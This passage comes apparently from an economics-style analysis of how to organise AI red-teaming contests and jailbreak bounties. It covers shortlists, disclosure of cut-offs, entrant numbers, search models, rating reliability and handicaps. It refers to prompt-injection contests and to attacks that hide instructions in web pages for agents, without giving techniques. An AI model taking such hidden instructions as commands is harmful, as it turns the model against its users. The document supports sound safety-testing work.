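An organiser could go further and publish the finalists' own ability scores. Each would then know exactly whom she was up against.

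Economists have a standard solution to this contest for two finalists with linear costs. Both choose their performance at random, because a rival could easily beat a predictable entry by a small margin. The weaker finalist also sometimes submits nothing, which happens in about 11% of cases if the abilities are 0.9 and 0.8.

In the earlier example with ten evenly spread registrants and two finalists, publishing both finalists' scores gives an expected best entry of 0.53 and an expected total of 0.78. These figures come from averaging the standard solution over the abilities of the top two registrants. Both are slightly lower than the 0.55 and 0.82 expected when only the cut-off is published, although the best entry is still well above the 0.45 of an open contest. As the number of registrants grows, the top two become nearly equal and the difference between the two policies disappears.

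Research on simpler contests also finds that revealing abilities can lower effort. Lu, Ma and Wang (2018), in *Ranking Disclosure Policies in All‐Pay Auctions*, consider two players who each value the prize at a high or a low amount. A player who values the prize more is willing to spend more to win it, much like an abler entrant. Despite the title, they do not study the publication of a ranking. They rank four policies that an organiser could commit to before seeing the players' values:

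1. Revealing nothing produces the most total effort.
2. Revealing the values only when both are high comes second.
3. Always revealing them comes third.
4. Revealing them only when both are low produces the least.

The players prefer the last policy and do equally well under the other three. Concealment is also the best policy for getting the prize to the player who values it most, and full disclosure is the worst. Lu and colleagues measure total effort, so their ranking of the policies may not hold for the best entry.

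Their result suggests that the effect of an announcement depends on its content as well as its level of detail. News that both players are strong does less damage than news that both are weak. A high published cut-off resembles the first kind of news, and a low one is closer to the second. But an organiser who announced only high cut-offs would gain little, because finalists could guess that an unannounced cut-off was low.

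Unlike the players in that model, shortlisted finalists have correlated abilities when the cut-off is secret, so a strong finalist has reason to expect a strong rival. *Disclosure Policies in All-pay Auctions with Affiliation* (Chen, Serena and Wang, 2023) studies a form of positive correlation between players whose values are either high or low. With two players, full disclosure lowers expected total effort whether the correlation is weak or strong, but with many players and a strong correlation, it tends to raise total effort. Players always gain from disclosure on average, which might help an organiser who struggles to recruit participants.

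The best policy can also depend on whether performance is capped. Chen and Serena (2023) add a cap on bids to a two-player contest and find that full disclosure produces more total effort than full concealment only when the cap is intermediate. A red-teaming contest has such a cap if entrants can reach the highest possible score, as the top five apparently did in Gray Swan's 2025 agent challenge.

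## When strong attacks are found by search

In the models discussed so far, except those in which entrants gamble, an entrant's skill and effort determine the quality of her entry. But a red-teamer who works by trial and error may spend a week on ideas that fail and then find one that works in an afternoon. Economists who study research contests treat each attempt as a draw from a distribution of possible results. An entrant pays for each draw and submits her best one, and the organiser keeps the best submission.

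When strong attacks are found by search, another entrant adds attempts, any of which might beat the best one so far. But she also lowers everyone else's chance of winning, which usually gives them less reason to keep trying. Theorists disagree about which effect is larger, and so about how many people an organiser should admit.

### Two experts or a crowd

Suppose an attack either works or fails, and entrants succeed independently of one another. If each of n entrants succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

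1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If two experts each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 36%. A group of 44 weaker entrants, each with a 1% chance, would do about as well. (These individual chances are invented for illustration.) The indirect prompt injection contest had 464 participants. With that many weaker entrants, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99%, and each of the two experts would need a 90% chance of success to match it.

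This calculation holds effort fixed, but a shortlist is meant to raise it. If competing on a shortlist of two raised each expert's chance by a third, to 0.27, the pair would still succeed only 46% of the time. Discouragement would have to cut each person's chance in the crowd from 1% to below 0.1% before all 464 together did worse than the original pair.

### Models that favour few entrants

*Digging for Golden Carrots* (Taylor, 1995) models firms that compete to find the innovation a sponsor values most. In each period before a deadline, a firm can pay for one more draw. Its best policy is to set a standard and stop once a result meets it. The sponsor cannot observe how hard the firms search, so it promises the winner a fixed prize. Taylor concluded that free entry is not optimal, because each firm searches less as the number of firms grows.

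Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, allowed contestants to differ and found that the best number of contestants is two for a large class of contests. Two are enough to create competition, and if they are evenly matched, each still has a 50% chance of the prize.

With only two places, it matters a great deal who fills them. Fullerton and McAfee argued that the usual kinds of auction would generally fail to pick the best-qualified contestants, and they designed one that succeeds. It relies on people paying more for a place if they expect to do well. In red-teaming, such an auction could shut out a talented attacker who has no money to bid.

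### A model that favours many entrants

Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, reached the opposite conclusion for many problems when only the best entry counts. They sorted problems into three types by the role of luck. In an expertise-based project, such as adapting a known chemical process, skill and effort determine the result. In an ideation project, such as designing a logo, each entrant submits one idea without knowing how much the organiser will like it. In a trial-and-error project, entrants run many experiments and submit the best result.

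Attacking an AI model most resembles trial and error. Each entrant decides in advance how many attempts to make, at a cost of c each. Every attempt is equally likely to be the best, so an entrant who makes m of the M total attempts has a probability of m/M of making the best one. This probability is calculated in the same way as an entrant's share of a prize pool divided in proportion to successes, except that it counts all attempts instead of only successes.

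If the prize is A, her expected payoff is Am/M − cm. One more attempt raises her chance of winning by about (M − m)/M², so she stops adding attempts when A(M − m)/M² = c. When all n entrants do the same, M = nm, and each makes

m = A(n − 1)/(n²c)

attempts. With a prize of $10,000 and a cost of $10 per attempt, two entrants make 250 attempts each, ten make 90 each and a hundred make about ten each. The total rises from 500 to 900 to 990. Each person tries less, but together they try more, so the best result improves.

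Terwiesch and Xu therefore find that free entry is always best for trial-and-error and ideation projects if the organiser wants only the best entry. They also advise against charging an entry fee for these projects, whereas the sponsor in Taylor's model can charge one. If the organiser cares about average quality instead, free entry is not best for any of their project types.

In this model, adding entrants improves the expected best result, but only by a limited amount. However many people enter, they make fewer than 1,000 attempts in total, and two entrants already make half that number. With the distribution that Terwiesch and Xu use, doubling the number of attempts improves the expected best result by about half the standard deviation of a single attempt.

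For expertise-based projects, free entry is best only if skill varies enough between people. Terwiesch and Xu also argued that every entrant reduces her effort as more people enter. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrects this claim by showing that some highly expert entrants work harder, because more entrants raise the best performance they should expect from their rivals.

### What separates the models

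The models differ mainly on whether a few people can make up for the missing attempts of those excluded. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) shows the difference most clearly because it solves the same contest with and without a limit on attempts.

In their model, N equally able entrants pay c for each attempt. Each sees the result before deciding whether to try again, and the best submission wins a prize of W. With no limit on attempts, everyone stops at the first result above a common standard. A result exactly at the standard is sure to lose, because every rival submits something better. Stopping there is worth nothing, so entrants raise the standard until another attempt is only just worth its cost. If an attempt beats the standard with probability p, it then has a one-in-N chance of winning. This means that pW/N = c, or

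p = Nc/W.

With the same $10,000 prize and $10 cost per attempt, two entrants each stop only after finding a result in the top 0.2%, which takes 500 attempts on average. Ten entrants each stop at a result in the top 1%, after an average of 100 attempts, and a hundred entrants each stop at the top 10%, after an average of ten. The expected total is always 1,000 attempts, so the entrants together spend an average of $10,000, the full value of the prize.

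Extra entrants therefore lower the standard without adding to the total number of attempts. Two entrants with a high standard make better use of the same number of attempts, because they keep going after poor results and stop after excellent ones. Ozdenoren and Erkurt proved that two is the best number of entrants for any distribution of results.

A limit on attempts can reverse this. The table compares the expected best result in three versions of the contest, with the expected total number of attempts in brackets. Quality follows an exponential distribution in which a single attempt averages 1. (The figures are calculations from the two papers' equilibrium conditions.)

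| Entrants | Attempts fixed in advance | Search with no limit | Search with at most 50 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.79 (500) | 7.71 (1,000) | 5.14 (85) |
| 10 | 7.38 (900) | 7.53 (1,000) | 6.75 (460) |
| 100 | 7.48 (990) | 7.49 (1,000) | 7.49 (1,000) |

A contest with two entrants produces the strongest result if they can search for as long as they like, but by far the weakest if each has only 50 attempts. With a hundred entrants, the rules have little effect on the result.

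The limit also changes how entrants respond to rivals. In the last column, they average 42 attempts each with one rival, 46 with nine and 10 with 99. When attempts are limited, some entrants run out before they find anything good, so a mediocre result sometimes wins. A few more rivals make that less likely, so entrants have reason to hold out for something better. Ozdenoren and Erkurt traced Taylor's earlier claim, that each additional entrant always lowers the standard, to a term missing from his derivation.

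They also consider an organiser who chooses both the prize and the number of entrants, and who counts the prize as a cost. For this organiser, larger fields are best when attempts are limited and the distribution of results has a heavy enough upper tail, meaning that extraordinary results are rare but not vanishingly rare. Attacks on AI models may well have such a tail, since most work in one place and a few work almost everywhere.

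#### Prizes in a search contest

When attempts are unlimited, the split of the prize money does not affect the best entry, provided that last place gets nothing. Every result above the standard is equally likely to finish in any position, so another attempt is worth the average prize regardless of the split. With ten entrants, nine equal prizes would produce the same strongest attack as a single prize, whereas in the contest without luck they reduced the best entry almost to nothing.

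This result depends on entrants being equally able and free to search for as long as they like. When entrants fix their attempts in advance, Terwiesch and Xu find that one prize is better than two for both ideation and trial-and-error projects. They also find that the organiser does better still by paying the winner a share of the winning entry's value, because a stronger entry then earns more as well as being more likely to win. This advantage shrinks as the contest grows. A red-teaming organiser could imitate this by paying the winner more for each additional model the attack defeats.

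### When more searchers make discovery less likely

A bounty for a universal jailbreak is closer to the Crowdsearch model, in which each person's only choice is whether to search. Gersbach and colleagues assume that people have different search costs, that each person knows only her own, and that all searchers are equally likely to succeed. People search only if their cost is below a threshold, which falls as the organiser invites more people.

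In one of their examples, anyone who searches is certain to succeed, but most people's costs are close to the full value of the prize. If the organiser invites two people, each has about a 17% chance of searching, and the chance of discovery is 31.1%. Inviting a third person lowers these figures to 11% and 29.2%. The chance of discovery starts to rise again once the organiser invites a fifth person.

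Adding an expert can also lower the chance of discovery, because it discourages the others from searching and that loss can outweigh the expert's own contribution. If the organiser adds someone who always searches but succeeds only 11% of the time to the original pair, the chance again falls from 31.1% to 29.2%. (The 11% comes from putting the example's numbers into the paper's formula.)

These losses are small, and they occur when the search is easy for anyone who tries. Gersbach and colleagues proved that inviting more people always helps if each searcher's chance of success is below a certain threshold. That threshold is about 9% in the example above, and about 71% if costs are instead spread evenly from zero upwards. If each person has perhaps a 1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, crowding out is unlikely to make a larger field worse than a smaller one.

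Inviting more people cannot guarantee that a strong attack is found if even the most capable person faces some minimum cost of searching. In an example with a prize of 1, costs spread evenly between 0.25 and 1.25, and a 50% chance of success for each searcher, the chance of discovery is 48% with ten people invited, 74% with a hundred and 79% with a thousand. It never exceeds 80%, because only about three people search on average, however many are invited. To raise the chance further, the organiser would have to increase the prize or reduce the cost of searching.

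### Evidence from software contests

Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, measured both effects of extra rivals using data from 2001 to 2007 on the elite division of TopCoder, the programming site. Entrants had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and faster correct solutions earned more points. TopCoder split the several hundred entrants at each event into "rooms" of up to 20, gave every room the same problems and awarded prizes by rank within each room.

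Rooms varied in size, partly because some people who signed up did not appear. The researchers could therefore compare rooms of different sizes that were given the same problem, and they adjusted for the skill ratings of the people in each room. Their sample covers 645 problems and 9,661 room-problem combinations.

The study measured a problem's uncertainty by counting the areas of knowledge it drew on. About half the problems belonged to a single area, such as geometry or sorting, and usually had a standard solution method. Scores varied more on problems that combined several areas. One of these, on calculating the chance of scoring in a basketball game, combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Only 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it.

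The table shows the estimated change in points for each additional rival. The average score in a room was about 283.

| Problems | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|
| All | −4.6 | −0.9 |
| One area of knowledge | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Several areas of knowledge | −2.3 | +2.2 |

Adding competitors lowered the average score for both kinds of problem, as the incentive argument predicts. More draws made up for most of the loss in the top score, and its overall change of −0.9 was not distinguishable from zero. On these estimates, going from 15 to 20 competitors would lower the top score by about 27 points on a single-area problem and raise it by about 11 on a problem that combines several areas.

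The evidence that rivals do less harm on uncertain problems is stronger than the evidence that they help. The 7.7-point gap between the two effects on the top score is statistically significant. But a rough calculation from the paper's standard errors gives the 2.2-point rise a margin of error of nearly four points, so the true effect could be zero.

Almost all the rooms had between 15 and 20 people, so the study cannot show whether two entrants are better than several hundred. The problems were also short exercises with known solutions, whereas a universal jailbreak may not exist. The paper sensibly recommends reserving open entry for highly uncertain problems, but its estimates are not a sound basis for choosing the size of a red-teaming contest.

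*Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti) analysed 2,775 contestants in 755 software contests with random assignment. Most contestants did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. This matches the corrected theory of expertise-based projects. If the same is true of red-teamers, an organiser who removes the weaker entrants could lose some effort from the strongest as well as some lucky discoveries.

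### When entrants share methods

The 99% figure for the crowd of 464 depends on their attempts being independent. Red-teamers read the same papers and learn from each other's published attacks, so many of them will try the same things and fail together.

Suppose the 464 entrants use only 44 different methods, and everyone who uses a given method succeeds or fails together. The 420 entrants who duplicate someone else's method then don't raise the chance of at least one success. If each method works with probability 0.01, that chance is 36%, no better than with two independent experts.

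The crowd can do even worse if everyone depends on the same weakness. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has this weakness. If it does, each entrant has a 10% chance of exploiting it, and otherwise nobody can succeed. Each person's overall chance is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 464 entrants succeeds is only about 10%, and adding more people would not help. Experts can also duplicate each other's work. If the two experts both rely on one method, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 36% to 20%.

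Sharing can also help, since one person may finish what another started. For the 44 methods to match 464 independent attempts, cooperation would have to raise each method's chance of success from 1% to about 10%. That might happen when a half-finished idea needs someone else's skill, but it seems unlikely in a group that is mostly copying.

An organiser who wants the strongest attack should therefore care more about the number of different methods than the number of entrants. Keeping attacks private during the contest, as Gray Swan required in 2025, helps preserve variety. Recruiting people from different fields may also help. Terwiesch and Xu cite a study of 166 problems on InnoCentive, a website where companies post scientific problems. The study linked success to attracting specialists with diverse interests.

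Variety is also the best reason to use outsiders. In Terwiesch and Xu's trial-and-error model, a company gains nothing from a contest unless outsiders' attempts cost less than its own, because it could run the same experiments itself. An AI developer can make many attempts with its own staff and automated tools, but it cannot easily come up with the ideas its staff would miss.

### Which model fits red-teaming

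The results of the indirect prompt injection contest look more like search than like the luck-free model. Successes grew in proportion to attempts, as they would if every attempt had the same chance of working. The 50 leading participants had about the same share of the successes as of the attempts, so their success rate per attempt was close to everyone else's, and on this measure they stood out for making more attempts.

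However, the evidence is partial. Skilled entrants may have chosen harder targets, which would hide their advantage. Reworded copies of earlier attacks also added to the count. Even in a search model, the number of successes can double while the expected best result improves only slightly. Most families of widely applicable attacks came from one person each, which suggests that skill or originality matters more for the strongest attacks than for ordinary successes.

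It is also unclear how much extra rivals discourage red-teamers. The prize pool in that contest was about 15 cents per attempt. If entrants had cared only about the cash, they could not have expected to cover their costs unless an attempt cost them less than that on average. Many probably took part for other reasons, such as enjoyment or reputation, and might not mind more rivals. But in the TopCoder data, extra rivals lowered average scores at least as much in contests with no cash prize as in contests with one.

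A contest that lasts a few weeks is probably best modelled as a search with limited attempts, by people who differ in skill and share some of their methods. A shortlist of two is then a risky way to look for the strongest attack, because the organiser gives up hundreds of chances at a rare discovery in return for more effort from two people who may not have time to make up the difference. The case for a larger field is strongest when each person's chance of success is small and entrants bring different ideas.

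The case for a small group is stronger in a bounty programme that runs for months and allows automated tools. A few experts could then make nearly all the attempts a crowd would have made, and with fewer rivals, each would have more reason to hold out for an exceptional result.

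## Whether organisers can identify the strongest attackers beforehand

A shortlist of two works only if the organiser can identify the two strongest entrants. Liu and colleagues assume that she can do so exactly, or that her scores are only slightly noisy. Data from coding contests suggest that past results predict later ones, but least precisely among the top contestants, where a two-person shortlist needs the most precision. A qualifying round could provide fresh evidence, but entrants may have reason to hold back in it.

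### How well ratings predict results

Competitive programming offers some of the best data, because the same people enter many similar contests. *An Elo-based Rating System for Topcoder Single Round Matches* (Batty, 2019, updated with results to May 2024) tests ratings against 817,969 individual results. Batty used the ratings to predict each player's rank, and counted an error of 1 when the actual rank was double or half the prediction. TopCoder's own ratings had an average error of 0.83, so their predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.8. Batty's improved ratings reduced this to about 1.7, so a player they predicted to finish tenth would typically finish around sixth or seventeenth.

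For players who finished in the top half of the upper division, even the improved ratings were wrong by a factor of nearly two. This is partly because the group includes everyone who did unexpectedly well. Batty also points out that results near the top are especially noisy, since one rival's unusual day can decide who comes first and who comes second. A lower-ranked player would need hundreds of rivals to have a bad day at once to gain as much on this scale.

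These errors combine mistakes about ability with luck on the day. Under the formula Batty uses, a player rated 100 points above a rival finishes ahead 64% of the time. An organiser who correctly identified the stronger of the two would therefore still see the weaker one finish ahead about a third of the time.

A single exceptional attack is also a weaker reason to invite someone than it looks. Batty found that extreme performances predict later results less reliably than ordinary ones, and so limited their effect on a player's rating.

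Ratings also go out of date. *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (2021) explains that TopCoder and Codeforces, another coding site, account for changes in skill only when a player competes. They therefore treat the rating of someone who returns after two years as just as certain as it was on the day she left. In Batty's best-fitting model, ratings adjust faster after a break, and the credit for recent activity halves about every 112 days.

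Players can also manipulate some rating systems. TopCoder's system made larger adjustments for players with erratic results, so a player could do badly on purpose to make her record erratic, then gain more from later good results than she had lost. *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* proposes a system in which a better past rank can never lower a player's current rating. This removes the incentive to do badly on purpose for players who want a high rating, but not for those who would benefit from looking weak.

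### Bug-bounty records, credentials and applications

Bug-bounty platforms also keep scores, but these are harder to interpret as measures of ability. On HackerOne, a researcher's reputation rises or falls with the outcome of each report. *Cryptography Vulnerabilities on HackerOne* (2021) gives the example of a researcher who loses ten points when a report is marked as spam. Such a score rewards reliability and volume, so someone with many modest findings could outrank someone with one brilliant finding.

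The number of findings also depends on when a researcher joins a programme. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne and found that each discovery reduced the chance of the next one faster than the payoff rose. Someone who joins a new programme early can therefore collect more findings than an equally able researcher who joins later. According to *Making Markets for Information Security* (2022), only around 20% of the findings that HackerOne manages are publicly listed, so outsiders also see only part of the record.

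Application forms are easier to collect than years of contest data, and many organisers use them. Sun and colleagues mention RoboMaster, a robotics competition that screens teams' résumés, and the start-up funder Y Combinator, which invites roughly the top 7% of applicants to interview on the basis of a short form. Neither example shows how often screening finds the best people.

Credentials may be a poor guide to who can find flaws. *Making Markets for Information Security* found that HackerOne researchers are spread around the world more like remote gig workers than like software developers, so a filter based on employers or universities could exclude many of them. An application form that asked about technical experience would also have counted against the Melbourne lawyer who ranked first on Gray Swan's original platform.

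Entrants with no contest history can also be skilled. Batty's model gives new players a starting rating about 51 points higher each year, because later newcomers could practise on old problems or had experience from other sites.

### Why red-teaming records may be less reliable

TopCoder's contests stayed similar for more than 20 years, whereas red-teaming targets change quickly. Someone who is good at talking a chatbot into breaking its rules may be worse at hiding instructions in a web page for an agent to read. Safeguards also change, so a past high score may partly reflect a method that no longer works.

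AI tools could change the ranking further. Gray Swan banned automated tools in its 2025 agent challenge, so its leaderboard measured what people could do mostly by hand. If a later contest allowed such tools, the best entrants might be those who can direct an automated search well or afford to run a large one.

If teammates share an account, the organiser may not know which of them found the strongest attacks, or whether that person will take part next time. Asking teams to record who found what would help.

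How much these problems matter in red-teaming is unknown, but even a fairly good test can fail when strong attackers are rare. Suppose that one of 50 applicants is exceptional. The test passes an exceptional person 80% of the time, but it also passes one ordinary applicant in ten, or about five people. If the organiser picks two people at random from those who pass, she includes the exceptional applicant only 31% of the time. If she has ten places, and fills any that are left at random from those who failed, she includes her 82% of the time. (The test is invented for illustration.)

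In the standard model, a shortlist of ten raises effort much less than a shortlist of two. But an organiser with an unreliable test may still prefer the longer one, because she could lose more by leaving out the best attacker than she would gain from the extra competition.

### The problem with a qualifying round

An organiser without good records could let everyone compete in a first round and admit the best performers to a final. Sun and colleagues study this design in an extension of their model, in which finalists know that they qualified but not exactly where they ranked. They conclude that no equilibrium exists in which everyone follows the same rule and abler entrants submit more in each round.

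Their proof works by contradiction, in three steps.

1. Suppose that such an equilibrium exists. The first round then ranks everyone by ability, so finalists have the same beliefs about each other as they would on a shortlist with a secret cut-off.
2. Work backwards from those beliefs. Only one rule for the final is possible, and given that rule, only one for the first round.
3. Suppose that everyone else follows these rules. An entrant can still gain by changing her first-round performance, because this also changes what she can infer from qualifying. The rules are therefore not an equilibrium.

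The proof relies on the paper's original formula for finalists' beliefs, which is wrong for the reasons given earlier, so it does not establish the result as written. For a contest with a single prize, however, a simpler argument leads to the same conclusion without that formula. (The argument does not appear in the paper.)

Suppose Ana does very slightly less in the first round than the rule requires and keeps her plan for the final. She could lose her place in the final only if she would otherwise have barely qualified. In that case she would almost certainly have been the weakest finalist, who wins nothing. Ana therefore saves effort in the first round, avoids some finals she would have lost, and gives up almost no chance of the prize. Everyone else has the same reason to do a little less, so the rule cannot be an equilibrium.

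Publishing the cut-off score would not give contestants a reason to work for the last place in the final. A finalist who learns that she barely qualified submits almost nothing and can expect to gain almost nothing. Paying every finalist a fee might solve this, because even the weakest would then gain from qualifying. But if the fee came out of the prize money, it would weaken competition in the final.

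Real entrants may work hard to qualify for other reasons, such as reputation or the hope of a job. But a red-teamer with an unusually strong attack might save it for the final so that her rivals underestimate her, or so that the developer has no time to block it. An organiser who judged her only on the qualifying round could leave her out.

### Splitting entrants into random groups

Moldovanu and Sela avoid much of this problem by dividing entrants into groups at random and sending each group's winner to the final. A finalist knows that her rival beat everyone in another group. She learns nothing about that group from her own first-round performance, so performing differently would not change her beliefs about her rival.

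Barely qualifying is also worth more when entrants are split into two groups. An entrant who narrowly wins her group may still be much stronger than the other group's winner, so she has a reason to work for a place in the final that the weakest qualifier from a single large group lacks.

With ten entrants whose abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two random groups of five would produce an expected best entry of 0.52 in the final, compared with 0.45 in an open contest and 0.55 with an accurate two-person shortlist and a published cut-off. Random groups therefore provide about 70% of the shortlist's gain without any advance information about ability. With very many entrants, the two methods produce the same best entry. (The figures for ten entrants come from putting numbers into the equilibrium formulas.)

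First-round entries would be very weak. An entrant of ability 0.9 would submit an entry of strength 0.02 in her group and 0.44 in the final, while one of ability 0.8 would submit less than 0.01 in her group. The organiser would have to rank these weak entries correctly, which could be difficult if luck or coarse scoring affects the results.

Moldovanu and Sela also assume that finalists cannot see each other's first-round performances. A public leaderboard would break this assumption and give entrants a reason to bluff. An organiser using random groups could keep first-round scores private until the final was over.

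In one of the paper's examples, with four entrants and costs that rise with the square of performance, giving each finalist a quarter of the prize money and the winner the other half raises total effort compared with a single prize. The example does not show whether this also improves the best entry.

### When everyone knows who is strongest

Knowing who is strongest can also reduce effort. If everyone knows that one entrant is far ahead, the others may give up, and she can then win without trying hard. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *Rigging the lobbying process*, show that an organiser may get more total effort by excluding her. In their model, the organiser is a politician who wants as much money as possible from lobbyists competing for a favour.

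Suppose three entrants value a prize at 10, 4 and 3.9, and everyone knows these values. Each unit of effort lowers an entrant's payoff by 1, and the entrant who makes the most effort wins. An entrant who values the prize at 10 behaves like one of ability 10 competing for a prize of 1, so the example also applies to differences in ability.

The second entrant will never spend more than 4, so the strongest never needs to either. In equilibrium, the strongest chooses an effort at random between 0 and 4, with an average of 2. The second does nothing 60% of the time and otherwise also chooses at random between 0 and 4, so her average is 0.8. The third does nothing. If v₁ and v₂ are the two highest values, the expected total is

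(v₁ + v₂)v₂ / (2v₁),

which is 2.8 here. The expected best effort is about 2.27.

If the organiser removes the strongest entrant, the other two are almost equally matched. The weaker one then makes no effort only 2.5% of the time. Expected total effort rises to about 3.85 and expected best effort to 2.58. These figures follow from the equilibrium that Gale and Stegeman (1994) restate in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*.

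Removing the strongest entrant helps only if the next two are close. With values of 10 and 4 at the top, the third entrant must value the prize at more than about 3.14 for exclusion to raise the total, and at more than about 3.51 for it to raise the best effort. (These thresholds also come from the equilibrium formulas.)

This would be a strange policy for red-teaming. The example assumes that performance depends only on effort. If strong attacks also depend on originality or luck, the person the organiser excludes may be the only one who would have found the best attack. The example is more useful as a warning that inviting a famous attacker and two much weaker rivals may not make any of them work hard.

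### Handicaps and winning margins

Gale and Stegeman argue that the organiser should handicap the strongest entrant instead of excluding her. She would win only if she beat everyone else by a fixed margin, and otherwise the prize would go to the best of the others.

In the example, the best margin is just under 6, the difference between the two highest values. The strongest entrant then chooses an effort between about 6 and 10, and the second behaves as before. The expected best effort rises to about 8 and the expected total to 8.8. The second entrant still wins 20% of the time, always with a weaker entry, but the organiser keeps the stronger one.

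Another option is to give the strongest entrant's work less weight. *Optimal Design of Research Contests* (Che and Gale, 2003) studies a buyer who wants an innovation but cannot write a contract for its quality. In a large class of contests, the buyer does best to invite two suppliers, who first innovate and then each name the prize they want. If the suppliers are unequal, the buyer should handicap the more efficient one. An earlier version (Che and Gale, 2000) specifies that the buyer should invite the two most efficient suppliers.

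Deng, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Information Favoritism and Scoring Bias in Contests*, describe how to set such a handicap when the organiser multiplies each entrant's performance by a fixed weight. If two entrants know each other's abilities and the value of the prize, a handicap that exactly cancels the stronger one's advantage maximises both the total and the winner's effort. In the example, the strongest entrant's work would count for 40% of its actual quality. The table compares the options. (The figures for handicaps and margins are calculations from the equilibrium conditions.)

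| Rule | Expected best effort | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Highest effort wins, everyone admitted | 2.27 | 2.80 |
| Strongest entrant excluded | 2.58 | 3.85 |
| Strongest entrant's work counts for 40% | 5.27 | 7.00 |
| Strongest entrant must win by almost 6 | 8.00 | 8.80 |

Both of the last two rules do much better than exclusion, but they require the organiser to know a lot about the entrants. Suppose the organiser sets a margin of 6 when the strongest entrant values the prize at only 9. The third entrant's effort may be as high as 3.9, so the strongest might need an effort of almost 10 to be sure of winning, which is more than the prize is worth to her. In equilibrium she makes no effort, and the other two compete as if the organiser had excluded her. The expected best effort falls from 8 to 2.58.

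Handicaps also reward people for hiding their ability. If an organiser based handicaps on past ratings, a strong red-teamer would have reason to do badly in small contests before entering a large one. A rating system in which better results always lead to a higher rating would not prevent this, because she would want a low rating.

Equalising the contest is not always best. Deng and colleagues study contests whose prize has an uncertain value, which could include red-teaming contests that offer the prospect of a job. An organiser who wants the most total effort should still treat both entrants equally. But one who cares about the winner's effort may do better to give one entrant private information about the prize's value and favour the other in the scoring. If the entrants differ in ability, the weaker one should get the information. Fu and Wu show that the usual advice to equalise contestants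 does not generally hold in raffle-like Tullock contests.

### Do dominant rivals discourage people in practice?

The best-known evidence comes from golf. *Quitters Never Win* (Brown, 2011) compared professional tournaments with and without Tiger Woods. When he played, other golfers scored about 0.2 strokes worse in the first round and 0.8 strokes worse over the whole tournament. Kellogg Insight reports that the effect disappeared when Woods was in a slump, and that Brown found no sign that the others were taking more risks. Brown concluded that they were not trying as hard.

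Connolly and Rendleman argue in *The (Adverse) Incentive Effects of Competing with Superstars* (2014) that Brown's result disappears once they correct flaws in her method. In *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?* (2017), Babington, Goerg and Kitchens explain that the result depended on which tournaments Brown included and how she allowed for conditions affecting every player in a tournament. They also cite a study by Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo, who found that golfers paired with Woods did no worse than others.

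Babington and colleagues then looked for the same effect among men and women in golf and alpine skiing, which had clear stars such as the golfer Annika Sörenstam and the skier Lindsey Vonn. They found little robust evidence that a star's presence affected other highly ranked competitors. They also found weak evidence that low-ranked competitors in women's skiing did better against a star.

Coding contests are closer to red-teaming and provide stronger evidence of discouragement. *Motives, Gender, and Experience* studied 1,677 coders in 38 TopCoder matches. TopCoder sorts coders by rating into two divisions, so those just above the dividing line face much stronger rivals than those of nearly the same ability just below it. The study compared these two groups and found that coders reduced their effort against much stronger rivals.

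This may not apply to the most skilled contestants, who did better when they faced more rivals in the contests that Boudreau and colleagues analysed. An organiser who wants the best entry cares mainly about these contestants.

A second prize might keep the other contestants working when one is almost certain to win. Babington and colleagues describe a model by Szymanski and Valletti in which weaker contestants facing a dominant rival compete mostly for second place, so moving money from the second prize to the first reduces their effort. A larger second prize could therefore raise total effort in a red-teaming contest with a clear favourite. It would improve the best entry less, unless the extra effort made the others a serious threat to the favourite.

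The golf and skiing studies measure how a star affects the other competitors. For an organiser seeking the strongest attack, it matters more whether the star works less when nobody can challenge her, as the theory predicts. Comparing tournaments with and without Woods cannot show this, because he has no scores in the tournaments he missed.

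## How scoring, pass marks and leaderboards affect effort

Entrants work towards whatever earns points, so an organiser can admit the right people, offer a large prize and still miss the strongest attack. Entrants also have less reason to put in extra work if luck or judging errors decide many of the places, because that work does less to improve their rank.

### What the organiser has to observe

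The organiser of a rank-order contest must put the entries in the right order, but doesn't need to know how far apart they are or how much work each one took. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) argue that paying by rank makes sense when rank is cheaper to observe than output. They point out that firms typically pay salespeople for what they sell, which is easy to count, whereas executives compete for promotion.

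In the standard model, which leaves out luck, the ranking also reveals who made the most effort.

The link is weaker in red-teaming. Platforms log attempts, but not the time an entrant spends reading, planning or testing ideas elsewhere. Someone who makes 20 attempts may have prepared for much longer than someone who makes 2,000, so paying for attempts would reward volume. Many platforms also record each attack only as a success or a failure, so they cannot rank successful attacks by strength.

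### How luck and error weaken the incentive

Lazear and Rosen's model shows how much noise matters. Two equally able entrants each choose an average quality, e, at a cost of C(e). Luck then moves each result up or down, and the better result wins. In equilibrium, both choose the quality at which

C′(e) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0).

The left side is the marginal cost, the cost of a little more quality. W₁ and W₂ are the prizes for winning and losing. The last term, g(0), is the probability density at zero of the difference between the two entrants' luck. It measures how often the contest is so close that a little more quality would change the winner.

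If each entrant's luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the difference between two entrants' luck has a standard deviation of s√2, and its density at zero, g(0), is about 0.28/s. Doubling s therefore halves the marginal reward for effort, and the organiser would have to double the gap between the prizes to restore it.

Suppose the prize gap is 1 and quality e costs e²/2, so the marginal cost is e. Each entrant then chooses a quality of 0.56 when s = 0.5 and 0.28 when s = 1.

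The effect on the best entry depends on where the noise comes from. If it comes from the search for attacks, more luck also makes an exceptional result more likely. In this example the two effects cancel out, and the formula gives an expected best entry of 0.85 at both levels of noise. If the noise comes from the judging, the attacks get no better, and the calculated quality of the best one falls by half. Noisy judging is therefore a much bigger concern for an organiser than luck in the search.

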